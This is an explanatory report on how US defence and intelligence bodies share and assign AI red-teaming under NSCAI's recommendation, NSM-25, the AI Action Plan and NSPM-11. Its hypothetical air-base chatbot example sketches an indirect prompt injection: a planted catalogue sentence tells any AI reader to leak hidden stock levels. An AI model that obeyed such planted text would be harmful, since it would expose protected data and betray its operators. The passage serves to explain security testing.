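# The Department of Defense, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the coordination of AI red-teaming

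## What is AI red-teaming, and which defence and intelligence bodies are involved?

AI red-teaming means testing an artificial intelligence system by trying to make it fail, break its rules or reveal dangerous abilities. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Department of Defense, the agencies of the intelligence community, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies. These bodies run their own AI systems and employ many of the government's best hackers. Skilled testers are scarce, though, and in 2021 a congressional commission proposed that the Department of Defense and ODNI build red teams for the whole government to share.

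### Red-teaming and the tests it resembles

The term comes from war games in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". Cybersecurity specialists later borrowed it. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes red-teaming in cybersecurity as a mature practice in which people with offensive hacking skills try to gain unauthorised access to a specific target. The meaning is less clear in AI, where many people take a red team to be just a group of testers who try to get a language model to produce output that its makers did not want.

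The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, officially defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, testers often work with the system's developer in controlled conditions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats the term more broadly, as an exercise in critical thinking that should also question how an organisation governs a system and what its designers initially assumed. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), however, warns that offering red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater".

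All of these uses involve someone who looks for failures and, in practice, changes tactics after each attempt. This is the easiest way to tell red-teaming from related practices. Suppose an air base gives its supply clerks a chatbot that looks up spare parts and drafts orders, but must hide certain stock levels from most users.

- **Benchmarking.** Evaluators put the same thousand questions, with known answers, to this chatbot and to its competitors, then compare the scores.
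- **Ordinary test and evaluation.** Clerks use the chatbot for a month on their normal work. Engineers check whether the part numbers are right, whether answers arrive in time and what happens when the network slows down.
- **AI red-teaming.** A tester tells the chatbot that the base commander needs the hidden stock levels at once. When that fails, the tester plants a sentence in a supplier's catalogue instructing any AI that reads it to add the figures to its next answer.
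- **Cyber red-teaming.** An authorised team tricks an administrator into typing a password on a fake login page, enters the server and copies the stock database. Nobody on the team needs to ask the chatbot anything.

Red-teaming is the adversarial part of test and evaluation, which official texts often expand to "test, evaluation, verification and validation", or TEVV. Benchmarking, another part, is starting to get its own guidance, and NIST sought comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, until the end of March 2026. In a pilot evaluation, NIST (2025) ran model testing, red-teaming and field testing separately and then combined the results, which makes sense because they produce different kinds of evidence. A benchmark produces a score that others can reproduce, whereas a red team produces a list of failures, and an empty list means only that these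 testers found nothing in the time they had. *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, argues that once developers have fixed what a red team found, the system should be called "safer" in the areas the team investigated, not "safe" in general.

AI red-teaming is hardest to distinguish from cyber red-teaming. A real intruder could use the doctored catalogue as a first step into the base's network, and MITRE treats the whole surrounding system as open to attack, including the supply chain and the people who use the AI. But the skills only partly overlap. A team that has spent years breaking into servers may never think of the catalogue, and a specialist in manipulating language models may not be able to reach the server. Agencies that plan to share testers have to decide which kind they mean.

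### What gets tested, and who has a claim on it

Arguments about who should do the testing depend heavily on what is being tested. The simplest case is AI that the government uses, such as the supply chatbot or software that picks out vehicles in drone footage. Here testers want to know whether the system will do its job, including when an enemy tries to fool it. The agency that uses the system has the strongest claim to test it, because it knows the mission, it holds the data, and its leaders bear the consequences. Those leaders also have legal duties. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the directive of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security agencies, makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping the use of AI within constitutional and privacy protections.

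Companies' frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, raise a different worry, that they might help a stranger cause serious harm. A model might find a way into a hospital's network, or explain a step in making a biological weapon. No single agency is responsible for such dangers, and the relevant expertise is scattered. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, describes the National Security Agency (NSA) as having one of the government's largest pools of cyber talent. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have classified facilities and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian model-testing body within NIST, has voluntary agreements with the developers.

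Those agreements matter because the government does not own the models. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that provides for developers to give the government early access to certain models. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

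Testers also examine foreign models to learn how advanced a rival's AI is, and whether a model has weaknesses or biases that would harm anyone who adopted it. In NSPM-11, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. CAISI, a civilian body, does some of this work too, and Horizon notes that it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, any agency can download the model and test it. If a foreign army keeps a model on its own servers, examining it requires spying.

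A single model can move between these groups. If the Pentagon buys a company's frontier model, it needs testing both for what a criminal could do with it and for how well it serves a military planner. The same result can be a concern in one test and an advantage in the other. Great skill at finding software flaws, for example, is a warning sign before public release but may be what a military cyber unit wants to buy. So one agency may not find what it needs in another's report, however thorough.

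### The Secretary, the Director and the agency between them

The Secretary of Defense heads the Department of Defense and has legal authority, direction and control over all its military services, defence agencies and central offices. The Secretary can order a weapon's software to be tested in a certain way.

The DNI is in a weaker position. Congress created the post in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had exposed how poorly the intelligence agencies shared information. The director leads the intelligence community, sets its priorities and shapes its main budget, but does not command most of its people. Of the community's eighteen members, nine belong to the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the intelligence branches of the armed services. Seven more belong to other departments, such as the FBI in the Justice Department. Only ODNI and the Central Intelligence Agency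 are outside any department. The DNI therefore depends largely on other departments' organisations to adopt a common approach to testing AI.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of both the Department of Defense, under the Secretary's authority, and the intelligence community, where the DNI sets priorities. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace, and serves as "National Manager" for the security of classified and military networks across the government.

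NSPM-11 reflects the NSA Director's two roles, as a subordinate of the Secretary and as an official with authority of his own. For one task, the White House instructed the Secretary to act "through the NSA Director". For another, it listed the NSA Director alongside the Secretary and the DNI, "under his National Manager authorities". Within the NSA, the unit most relevant to AI red-teaming is the AI Security Center, which works on protecting AI systems and, according to Horizon, collaborates with CAISI on evaluations.

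### National security systems

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 puts "national security systems" in a separate class from other government computer systems. A system belongs to this class if its use involves intelligence activities, code-making and code-breaking for national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. Systems critical to directly carrying out military or intelligence missions also qualify, except those used for routine administrative work such as payroll and logistics. The class also includes any system that always operates under the procedures for protecting classified information.

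On the base's ordinary office network, the supply chatbot is probably routine logistics software and so falls outside the definition. The same chatbot becomes part of a national security system if it is installed on a classified network, even though its code is unchanged.

Such systems follow separate rules mainly because the ordinary ones depend on some openness. Civilian agencies work under the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, and the Department of Homeland Security can issue binding security directives to them. Applying this oversight to a system that intercepts foreign communications would let many more people know how it works and where it is weak. The 2014 act therefore exempts national security systems from most of these civilian powers and leaves responsibility with the agencies that operate them. The Secretary of Defense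 and the DNI have additional powers over systems whose compromise would cripple a military or intelligence mission.

AI policy has followed the same division. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the director of OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for such systems, 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems. It also asked them to keep that policy as consistent with the civilian rules as they reasonably could. Because of this division, a good civilian standard for red-teaming does not bind the systems where a failure might do the most damage unless someone with authority over those systems adopts it.

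### Names in December 2026

Two sets of name changes have made official texts harder to follow. Since an executive order of 5 September 2025, the Department of Defense has also used the name "Department of War", which the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls a secondary designation. A formal change needs an act of Congress, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. "Secretary of War" in a presidential order therefore means the Secretary of Defense.

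The second wave of name changes began on 29 September 2026, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in executive branch documents. The new term keeps the old legal definition, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies were still mixing the two terms in early December. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The current DNI, Jay Clayton, also leads a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI policy, an appointment covered in October by Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until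 2025.

### What "in charge" can mean

In disputes over which agency is in charge of AI testing, people often confuse four jobs. Leading means making the decision and answering for it. Coordinating means getting others to share information and avoid duplicating work, usually without the power to give them orders. Setting standards means writing the test methods and pass marks. Carrying out tests means having people try to break the model.

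In its June 2026 executive order, the White House told the Treasury, the Department of Defense (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities together. Only the NSA Director, after consulting others, determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model", one that passes the benchmark's threshold. The developer still decides whether to release the model.

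The division is less clear in NSPM-11. The White House asked the Secretary of Defense, acting through the NSA Director, and the DNI to write standardised testing methods, but did not specify who would apply them. It also told agencies to "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with AI companies when practicable, without naming a coordinator.

An agency could be in charge of red-teaming without employing any red-teamers. MITRE proposed something close to this in 2024, under which independent parties would test high-risk systems before the government acquired them, and oversight offices would answer to the administration for the results. ODNI would be the oversight office for the intelligence community, and a joint NIST and Commerce group would oversee civilian agencies. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, would oversee the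 Department of Defense in consultation with the CDAO.

Horizon reports that OpenAI and others have argued that the evaluation of companies' models belongs under a civilian agency, not an intelligence agency. That could mean moving the final decision, the setting of standards, or the testers themselves. The dispute looks easier to resolve if these are treated separately, because a civilian body could take over one while NSA staff kept doing another.

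## Where did the proposal for shared red teams come from?

The proposal that the Department of Defense and ODNI build shared AI red teams comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress created the fifteen-member commission to advise on AI and national security. Its members included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. The commission delivered its final report, which contains a two-sentence recommendation on red teams, on 1 March 2021. According to FedScoop, the report ran to more than 700 pages, and its main message was that the government needed to field AI fast.

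### What the commission asked for

*Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the first chapter of NSCAI's final report, argued that engineers had almost always treated the protection of AI systems as an afterthought. It cited a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and an estimate that less than 1% of spending on AI research went to security. The commission wanted every agency to work out how an enemy could attack its key AI systems, and it told the government to create dedicated red teams.

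The commission wrote that so few people had the necessary expertise and experience that the Department of Defense and ODNI "should consider" setting up "government-wide communities" of red-teamers, which many AI projects could draw on.

"Should consider" is a weak instruction. An official could satisfy it by holding one meeting on the idea and then dropping it. In this passage, the commission did not choose which of the two organisations should lead, and it set no budget or deadline. It was more direct on other subjects in the same chapter, where it said that the White House's science office "should take the lead" in creating a task force on authenticating digital media, and asked for money for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to coordinate work on detecting disinformation.

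Nobody seems to have weakened the sentence at the last minute, since NSCAI had used the same verb in a public draft that January and in *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2020. *Key Considerations* suggested pools inside a single military service or intelligence agency, "or higher", and did not mention scarcity. The January draft proposed a pool for the whole government, sponsored by ODNI and the Department of Defense.

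The commission's own experts did not fully adopt the larger version. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) gave scarcity as the reason for sharing but kept the older scale of a service or an agency, "or higher". Eric Horvitz had chaired the commission's work on responsible AI, and the paper came out a month after the final report. The scale matters in practice because the Air Force can pool testers among its own programmes whenever it likes, whereas a government-wide pool needs the agreement of departments that neither the Secretary of Defense nor the DNI commands.

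The idea was also separate from the commission's main plans for testing. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI's summary of its chapter on that subject, asked the Department of Defense to modernise its test and evaluation and NIST to supply standards and metrics, but did not mention shared red teams.

### The national hub

Federal News Network described the recommendation as a call for ODNI and the Department of Defense to create one "red team". That is closer to a different proposal, from *Building Trust Through Testing*, which the commission cited in a footnote. Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz published the report in October 2020 through Flournoy's consultancy, WestExec Advisors. Flournoy had run policy at the Pentagon and Haines had been deputy director of the CIA. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on the future of AI, recommended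 a $540,000 contract with WestExec for a report on how the Pentagon tests deep learning systems.

The proposal, as quoted by NSCAI, was for "a national AI and ML red team as a central hub" (ML is machine learning). The hub would bring together military operators and analysts, AI researchers, and the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It would be an independent organisation and would attack systems in a simulated operational environment, as a realistic adversary would. The intelligence agencies were included because of this last aim. A researcher may know many ways to fool an image classifier, but someone who studies a foreign army has a better idea of which ones that army would try.

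The hub was part of a broader plan for testing. According to an article republished by CSET, the plan also called for a team drawn from across the military services that would report to the deputy secretary of defense, and for new authority from Congress to buy testing tools. CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development* reports Flournoy's warning at the launch event that adversaries would try to poison data and make systems malfunction. She said the Pentagon and the intelligence community therefore needed to invest in red-teaming. Jane Pinelis, who led testing at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, described a fear inside the department that testing could become a "bottleneck", which could easily happen at a single hub with a single waiting list.

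NSCAI called the hub "a similar recommendation" to its own, but the two designs put different people in control. A hub has a director who hires the testers and decides which system they attack next. It can also report a weapon's flaws without working for the officer who is buying it. In a community, testers could stay on their own agencies' payrolls and share people, tools and findings. This is cheaper and threatens nobody's budget, but nobody could order the NSA's testers, for example, to work on a Coast Guard system. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, combined the two designs in its work on countering autonomous systems. It wanted the military departments to set up red teams and one senior official to champion a community across the Department of Defense, according to DSIAC's *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary*.

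Haines became Director of National Intelligence in January 2021, weeks before the commission published its final report. She had just put her name to a stronger version of what the commission was asking her to consider. But she could not have staffed the proposed hub without the Secretary of Defense, because two of its three intelligence agencies, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, belong to the Department of Defense.

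### The argument from scarcity

The only reason the commission gave for sharing red teams was that skilled testers are scarce. The argument also requires that testers' methods carry over between systems and that each agency needs testers only some of the time. If either condition fails, a pool would save nothing.

Skilled people seemed to be rare in 2021. DeHenre (2021), an Air Force intelligence officer who had just finished a research fellowship on attacks against machine learning, expected a new Pentagon AI red team to struggle at first for lack of technical expertise and perhaps to hire contractors. Whether skilled people are still rare depends on the kind of testing. In late 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a pilot exercise with NIST that was open to all US residents. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) presents it as the first public event of its kind, with entry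 requirements kept loose to attract people from many backgrounds. Agencies can probably find plenty of people to coax a chatbot into breaking its rules, but the exercise provides little evidence about how many people can attack a drone's targeting software and also hold a security clearance.

Automated red-teaming weakens the claim further. Usually, one AI model writes attacks on another, reads the responses and refines the attempts that came closest to succeeding, thousands of times if necessary. In 2021, Horvitz and colleagues recommended software tools and simulation to help red teams. The June 2026 executive order is based on the assumption that some models are good enough at hacking to worry the White House. If they are, they can presumably do much of a red team's work too. People still have to decide which failures matter, check that apparent successes are real, and get permission to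 connect the attacking model to a classified system. People who can do this may be scarcer than people who can write the attacks.

Automation also lets agencies share attack software, and ten of them can run copies of it on the same day. DARPA took a step in this direction with its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme. MeriTalk reports that the programme's researchers built a testbed and virtual tools that others could use to check their defences.

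The case that methods carry over is more mixed. DeHenre describes a well-known experiment in which Google researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, which led an image-recognition network to label it a gibbon. Many machine-learning systems are vulnerable to such small changes, so a team that has mastered the technique has a head start on the next target. How well it works in the field is less certain. DARPA's *SABER*, the page for a newer programme on attacking battlefield AI, notes that researchers usually test such attacks under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. Flournoy herself said that "a one-size-fits-all approach" would not work for testing.

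In the supply chatbot example from the previous section, a visiting team could bring the doctored-catalogue trick from another agency, but it would need a supply officer to explain which stock levels an enemy would most like to see. Visiting teams need this knowledge of the mission, which is a good reason to include military operators in the hub, as Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz proposed.

The claim that each agency needs testers only occasionally looks the weakest, because it conflicts with the commission's own advice. NSCAI's testing chapter called for continuous testing, and Horvitz and colleagues wanted agencies to test again whenever they moved a system to a new setting or the system kept learning in use. That requires a red team for longer than the few months needed to test a system once before fielding it. Demand was also growing. Work said in 2021 that the Joint AI Center had received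 130 requests for help from the military's combatant commands, Federal News Network reported. The Department of Defense could surely keep a red team busy all year, but a small agency with two AI systems probably could not, and it has the most to gain from a shared red team.

### Ten agencies and three teams

Sharing could reduce the number of red teams the government pays for. As an invented example, suppose ten agencies each need a red team for three months a year. If each agency keeps its own, the government pays for ten teams that are each busy 25% of the time. The work adds up to 2.5 team-years, so three shared teams could do all of it and be busy 83% of the time.

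The drawback is waiting. Suppose each agency needs its three months in one particular quarter of the year, that the quarters fall at random, and that the year starts with no backlog. Three teams can serve three agencies per quarter. In about four years out of five, at least one quarter will bring four requests or more, and somebody will have to wait. Extra teams shorten the queue at the price of more idle time:

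| Arrangement | Time each team is busy | Years in which at least one agency waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate teams | 25% | None |
| Five shared teams | 50% | 8% |
| Four shared teams | 63% | 31% |
| Three shared teams | 83% | 79% |

Four or five shared teams seem to be better value than three. They still cost at most half as much as ten separate teams, and there is no queue in most years.

Real requests would probably come in clusters, however, because many agencies will want to test a much better model as soon as a company releases it. If all ten ask in the same quarter, three teams will need a year to serve them, and the last agency will wait nine months. A hub's director could decide who goes first, but a community would have to agree on a rule beforehand or argue about each case.

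The savings also shrink as testing becomes more continuous. If each agency needs a team for nine months a year instead of three, the work comes to 7.5 team-years. If shared teams are busy 83% of the time, that work would take nine teams, and sharing would save only one.

### After the report

Six months after the commission's recommendation, in September 2021, DeHenre was still urging the Department of Defense to create an AI red team. She wanted the department to lead and staff the team itself, because she thought it should not outsource some parts of warfare, and to use it as a single point of contact for laboratories, allies and other agencies. In 2024 MITRE proposed another central body, a National AI Center of Excellence, which would pool findings more than testers, through a centre where government and industry could share information on AI risks.

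The bluntest evidence comes from a March 2025 presentation to potential bidders for work on SABER. DARPA (2025) stated that "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist", leaving the military unaware of weaknesses that could matter in combat. The programme's goal was to build an "exemplar AI red team", a model for the Department of Defense to follow. DARPA could hardly have said this if the national hub of 2020 had been operating. However, DARPA was promoting a programme to fill the gap, so it had a reason to describe it starkly. The statement also concerns AI on the battlefield, so it does not rule out shared work on language models or inside classified programmes.

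Others described similar gaps. Army Colonel Bastian told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that the military needed to develop new red-teaming capabilities for AI. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, urged the department to move beyond ad hoc or vendor-run evaluations.

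So the hub probably did not exist by early 2025, at least for weapons and other fielded systems. It is harder to tell what became of the "communities", because the commission never defined them and a regular meeting of testers from several agencies might count as one. In NSPM-11, the White House asked the heads of the same two organisations for common testing methods, which agencies can adopt without sharing testers.

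## How do presidential directives divide the work?

Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump issued three documents that divided AI testing among federal agencies. In National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, Biden made a civilian institute the main contact for AI companies and gave the most secret kinds of testing to specialists. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept a civilian body in the lead for testing companies' models. In NSPM-11, issued in June 2026, Trump gave the Secretary of Defense, the DNI and the NSA Director a series of joint tasks but put none of them in charge of red-teaming.

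### One civilian contact and several specialists

Biden signed NSM-25, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 24 October 2024. It made the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, "the primary United States Government point of contact with private sector AI developers", so companies with unreleased models knew which office to contact. Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness* (2024), a law firm's summary, calls this designation a "coronation".

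The institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, according to DLA Piper's *White House issues first-ever National Security Memorandum on AI*. Its testers would look for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with cyber attacks. The institute also had to write testing guidance for developers. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)* (2024) lists its subjects, including how to measure abilities relevant to biological weapons and how to check that a company's safeguards work.

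Biden assigned the most sensitive tests to other agencies. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop a way to run rapid classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities. The Energy Department, working with its nuclear weapons arm, was to test whether models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological dangers. R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* notes that this work included red-teaming and required both classified and unclassified facilities. Such a split is practical because most of the people who can tell whether a model has correctly explained how to shape a nuclear bomb's core may not discuss the answer outside a secure room.

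The institute's remit did not cover the government's own use of AI for national security. An agency that wanted to use a model for that purpose had to evaluate it itself. So in 2024 the government already evaluated companies' models separately from its own AI.

Agencies had little time to carry out NSM-25 under Biden, who signed it. The AI Security Center's 120-day deadline fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Trump took office and revoked the executive order that the memorandum was based on, but NSM-25 stayed in force until June 2026.

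### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan recommends actions but, unlike a presidential memorandum, sets no deadlines. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (June 2026) describes the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. Recommendations on testing appear in all three.

CAISI got the most important tasks. It was to lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, working with the developers and with agencies with expertise in cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It was also to lead in assessing rival countries' models for back doors and foreign influence, with help from the national security agencies.

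The Department of Defense and ODNI had smaller parts. The Pentagon was to set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, and ODNI was to lead work on an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. The plan also included a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems, but none of these measures provided a red team that other agencies could use.

At least twice a year, CAISI was to bring agencies and researchers together to share what they had learned about building evaluations. This was the closest equivalent to the "communities" that NSCAI had proposed in 2021. Such meetings spread expertise at very little cost, but they don't provide a red team to an agency that lacks one.

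### The tasks in NSPM-11

In NSPM-11, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance." This ended the institute's status as primary contact, and the White House named no successor. Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses CAISI, and he assigned that department none of the memorandum's tasks.

Trump did not withdraw the AI Action Plan, though, and three days earlier he had signed the June 2026 executive order on early access to companies' models. CAISI therefore kept its assignments, but they were based on a set of recommendations, while the security agencies now had a presidential memorandum with dates in it.

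The table shows the tasks that bear on testing, with deadlines counted from 5 June 2026.

| Task and clause | Lead | Partners | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems, 3(c) | Committee on National Security Systems; OMB director | President's science adviser; intelligence agencies | 90 days (3 September) |
| Roadmap for secure computing, including an AI test range, 4(b) | President's science adviser; OMB director | Secretaries of Defense and Energy; DNI; NSA Director | 90 days (3 September) |
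| Partnerships with willing companies, 4(c) | Secretaries of Defense and Energy; DNI; NSA Director, through the AI Security Center | President's science adviser | 120 days (3 October) |
| Collection and analysis of foreign AI, 4(e) | DNI | Intelligence agencies | None |
| Joint exchanges of AI data and models, 4(f) | DNI; Secretaries of Defense and Energy; NSA Director | None named | 120 days (3 October) |
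| Reserve of AI experts from outside government, 5(b) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Secretary of Homeland Security; DNI; Secretaries of Defense and Energy; president's science adviser; others | 120 days (3 October) |
| Joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices, 5(e) | DNI; Secretary of Defense; NSA Director | Secretaries of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury; White House reviewers, including the science adviser | 120 days (3 October) |
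| Standardised methods of test and evaluation, 5(f) | Secretary of Defense, through the NSA Director; DNI | Science adviser and National Cyber Director, as reviewers | 120 days (3 October) |

A test range would give agencies a place to attack AI systems without endangering real operations. Clause 4(b) required a roadmap within 90 days, which "should include" setting up a range if Congress provides the money. Two White House officials lead this work, so neither the Secretary of Defense nor the DNI can settle the design alone. The clause leaves open who would run the range and whether agencies would share its staff as well as its computers.

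The memorandum mentions red-teaming only in clause 4(c), under which partnerships with companies "may include" joint AI red-team exercises. These partnerships are meant to help companies protect their technology, particularly against "malicious distillation attacks". Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* connects the clause to a White House statement in April that Chinese laboratories had sent American models millions of queries to replicate their abilities.

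Given that purpose, a joint exercise might have NSA staff play a foreign laboratory, opening thousands of fake accounts and trying to copy the company's model from its answers while the company's engineers try to spot them. It would test how well the company guards its model, but would provide little evidence about whether the model can help someone build a weapon or whether the supply chatbot from the first section leaks stock levels. No company has to take part, since the clause covers only "willing" ones.

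The wording of 4(c) also leaves unclear which leads must work through the AI Security Center. The list of leads ends with "the NSA Director, through the AI Security Center". If the last phrase applies only to the NSA Director, which seems the natural reading, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and ODNI can each approach companies through their own staff. If it applies to all four, they must all approach companies through the Center.

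**Foreign AI.** The DNI is solely responsible for the work in 4(e), which also covers foreign uses of AI and the policies of foreign governments. This work overlaps with CAISI's job of assessing rival countries' models under the AI Action Plan. The White House did not make the obvious division between models that anyone can download and models that only spies can reach. It asked the Secretary of State to plan how to share the DNI's findings with allies.

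Clause 4(f), which covers data and model exchanges, comes closest to pooling in the ordinary sense. The exchanges are supposed to make data and models available across several "enclaves" (separately secured networks) for missions the agencies share. If five agencies took the same document-searching model from an exchange, one good red team could find its flaws for all five, but an overlooked flaw would reach all five at once. Sharing test results along with the models would be the obvious precaution, but 4(f) does not mention test results.

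**Risk strategy and test methods.** Clauses 5(e) and 5(f) both concern common rules. The strategy in 5(e) sets baseline security practices, which presumably include who may alter a model and how to store it. The methods in 5(f) concern test and evaluation, including how to verify that high-security systems meet requirements and continue to meet them over time. Common rules on red-teaming would therefore fit most naturally under 5(f), although the clause does not use the term.

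Task 5(f) is probably the most important one for sharing scarce testers. One agency can rely on another's report only if it knows how long the testers had, what access they had and what they counted as a successful attack. If agencies agree on methods, a single test can serve several of them without any tester changing employer. However, 5(f) requires the Secretary and the DNI only to submit methods for review. Agency heads must revise their policies to match the guidance issued under section 3 of the memorandum, but the test methods come under section 5. The Secretary can still order the Pentagon to use the methods, while most other agencies have a weaker duty to do so.

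NSCAI argued for sharing because of a shortage of people, and clause 5(b) provides a way to bring in people from outside. It requires the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts whom agencies can call on. Some of them might be red-teamers. The White House did not say how many experts the reserve should have or what they should specialise in, and outside experts without a security clearance cannot work on most of the systems that NSPM-11 covers.

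### Many leads and no leader

The White House made the DNI the sole lead on one of the eight tasks, the work on foreign AI. For each of the other seven, it either named several leads or gave the job to someone outside both the Pentagon and ODNI. Joint leadership makes some sense, because the DNI cannot give the Secretary of Defense orders, and the Secretary has no power over the Energy Department's laboratories. If the White House had put one of them in charge of red-teaming, the others could have ignored that leader.

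Dividing the work among several leads causes problems when they disagree or when they all want the same thing from the same company. Agencies have to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". An official in a hurry can decide that coordination is not practicable, and no one is responsible for reviewing that decision. Many agencies may also be approaching the same companies. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) lists both the FBI and ODNI among the agencies that are to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies.

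The president's science adviser comes closest to being a coordinator, and leads, partners on or reviews six of the eight tasks. The adviser could use the reviews to reject two incompatible sets of rules. But this is oversight of documents, and an adviser with a small White House staff is unlikely to assign red teams to particular models.

If the air base in the earlier example moves its supply chatbot to a classified network, one committee writes the policy governing it with OMB, the Secretary and the DNI write the methods for testing it, and the base's commander answers for its lawful use. NSPM-11 does not specify who should spend two weeks red-teaming the chatbot, so that depends on whether the Air Force or the Pentagon has assigned someone.

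### The termination rule and Anthropic

Agencies can test a company's model only while they have access to it, and one clause of NSPM-11 could disrupt that access. Under 3(b), the Secretary of Defense, the DNI and other agency heads, each for their own systems, must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. They can end a contract for default, when the company has failed to perform, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants the contract. The rule also covers subcontractors.

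Section 2(c) contains the policy most likely to cause trouble. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can stop them from using an AI system on which military or intelligence staff depend, or disable, degrade or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This also helps red-teamers, because a test result describes one version of a model and loses much of its value if the developer replaces that version without notice. But it could slow down repairs, because a developer who discovers a serious flaw may have to wait for approval before fixing it.

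The background is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz discuss it at length in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden. By Nguyen's account, Anthropic refused to drop two contract limits, which barred using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes". It declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger government systems, and turned to other vendors. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House fact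 sheet.

In the dispute, Nguyen separates the question of who controls a system once it is in use from the question of what the government may lawfully do with it. Section 2(c) gives control to the government. On lawful use, the White House ruled out unlawful domestic surveillance immediately and left weapons to a later revision of the Pentagon's rules. Nguyen considers it unresolved whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to set the limits.

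Agency heads may grant exceptions to the termination rule for up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements." So an agency could stop using a company's model for its missions and still pay to have it red-teamed. That makes sense, because a model can threaten national security whether or not the Pentagon uses it.

The exception is fairly hard to use. It is available only if an agency chooses to set up a waiver process, and the agency's head must then personally report every exception in writing to two White House officials within 30 days. A cautious agency head might prefer to give up the contract. However, the rule applies to contracts, so it may not affect voluntary testing agreements under which the government buys nothing. If so, CAISI's agreements with developers would remain as a back-up when the Pentagon is in a dispute with a company. Horowitz asks how the United States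 would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies, and the question applies to testing as much as to use.

### What became of the deadlines

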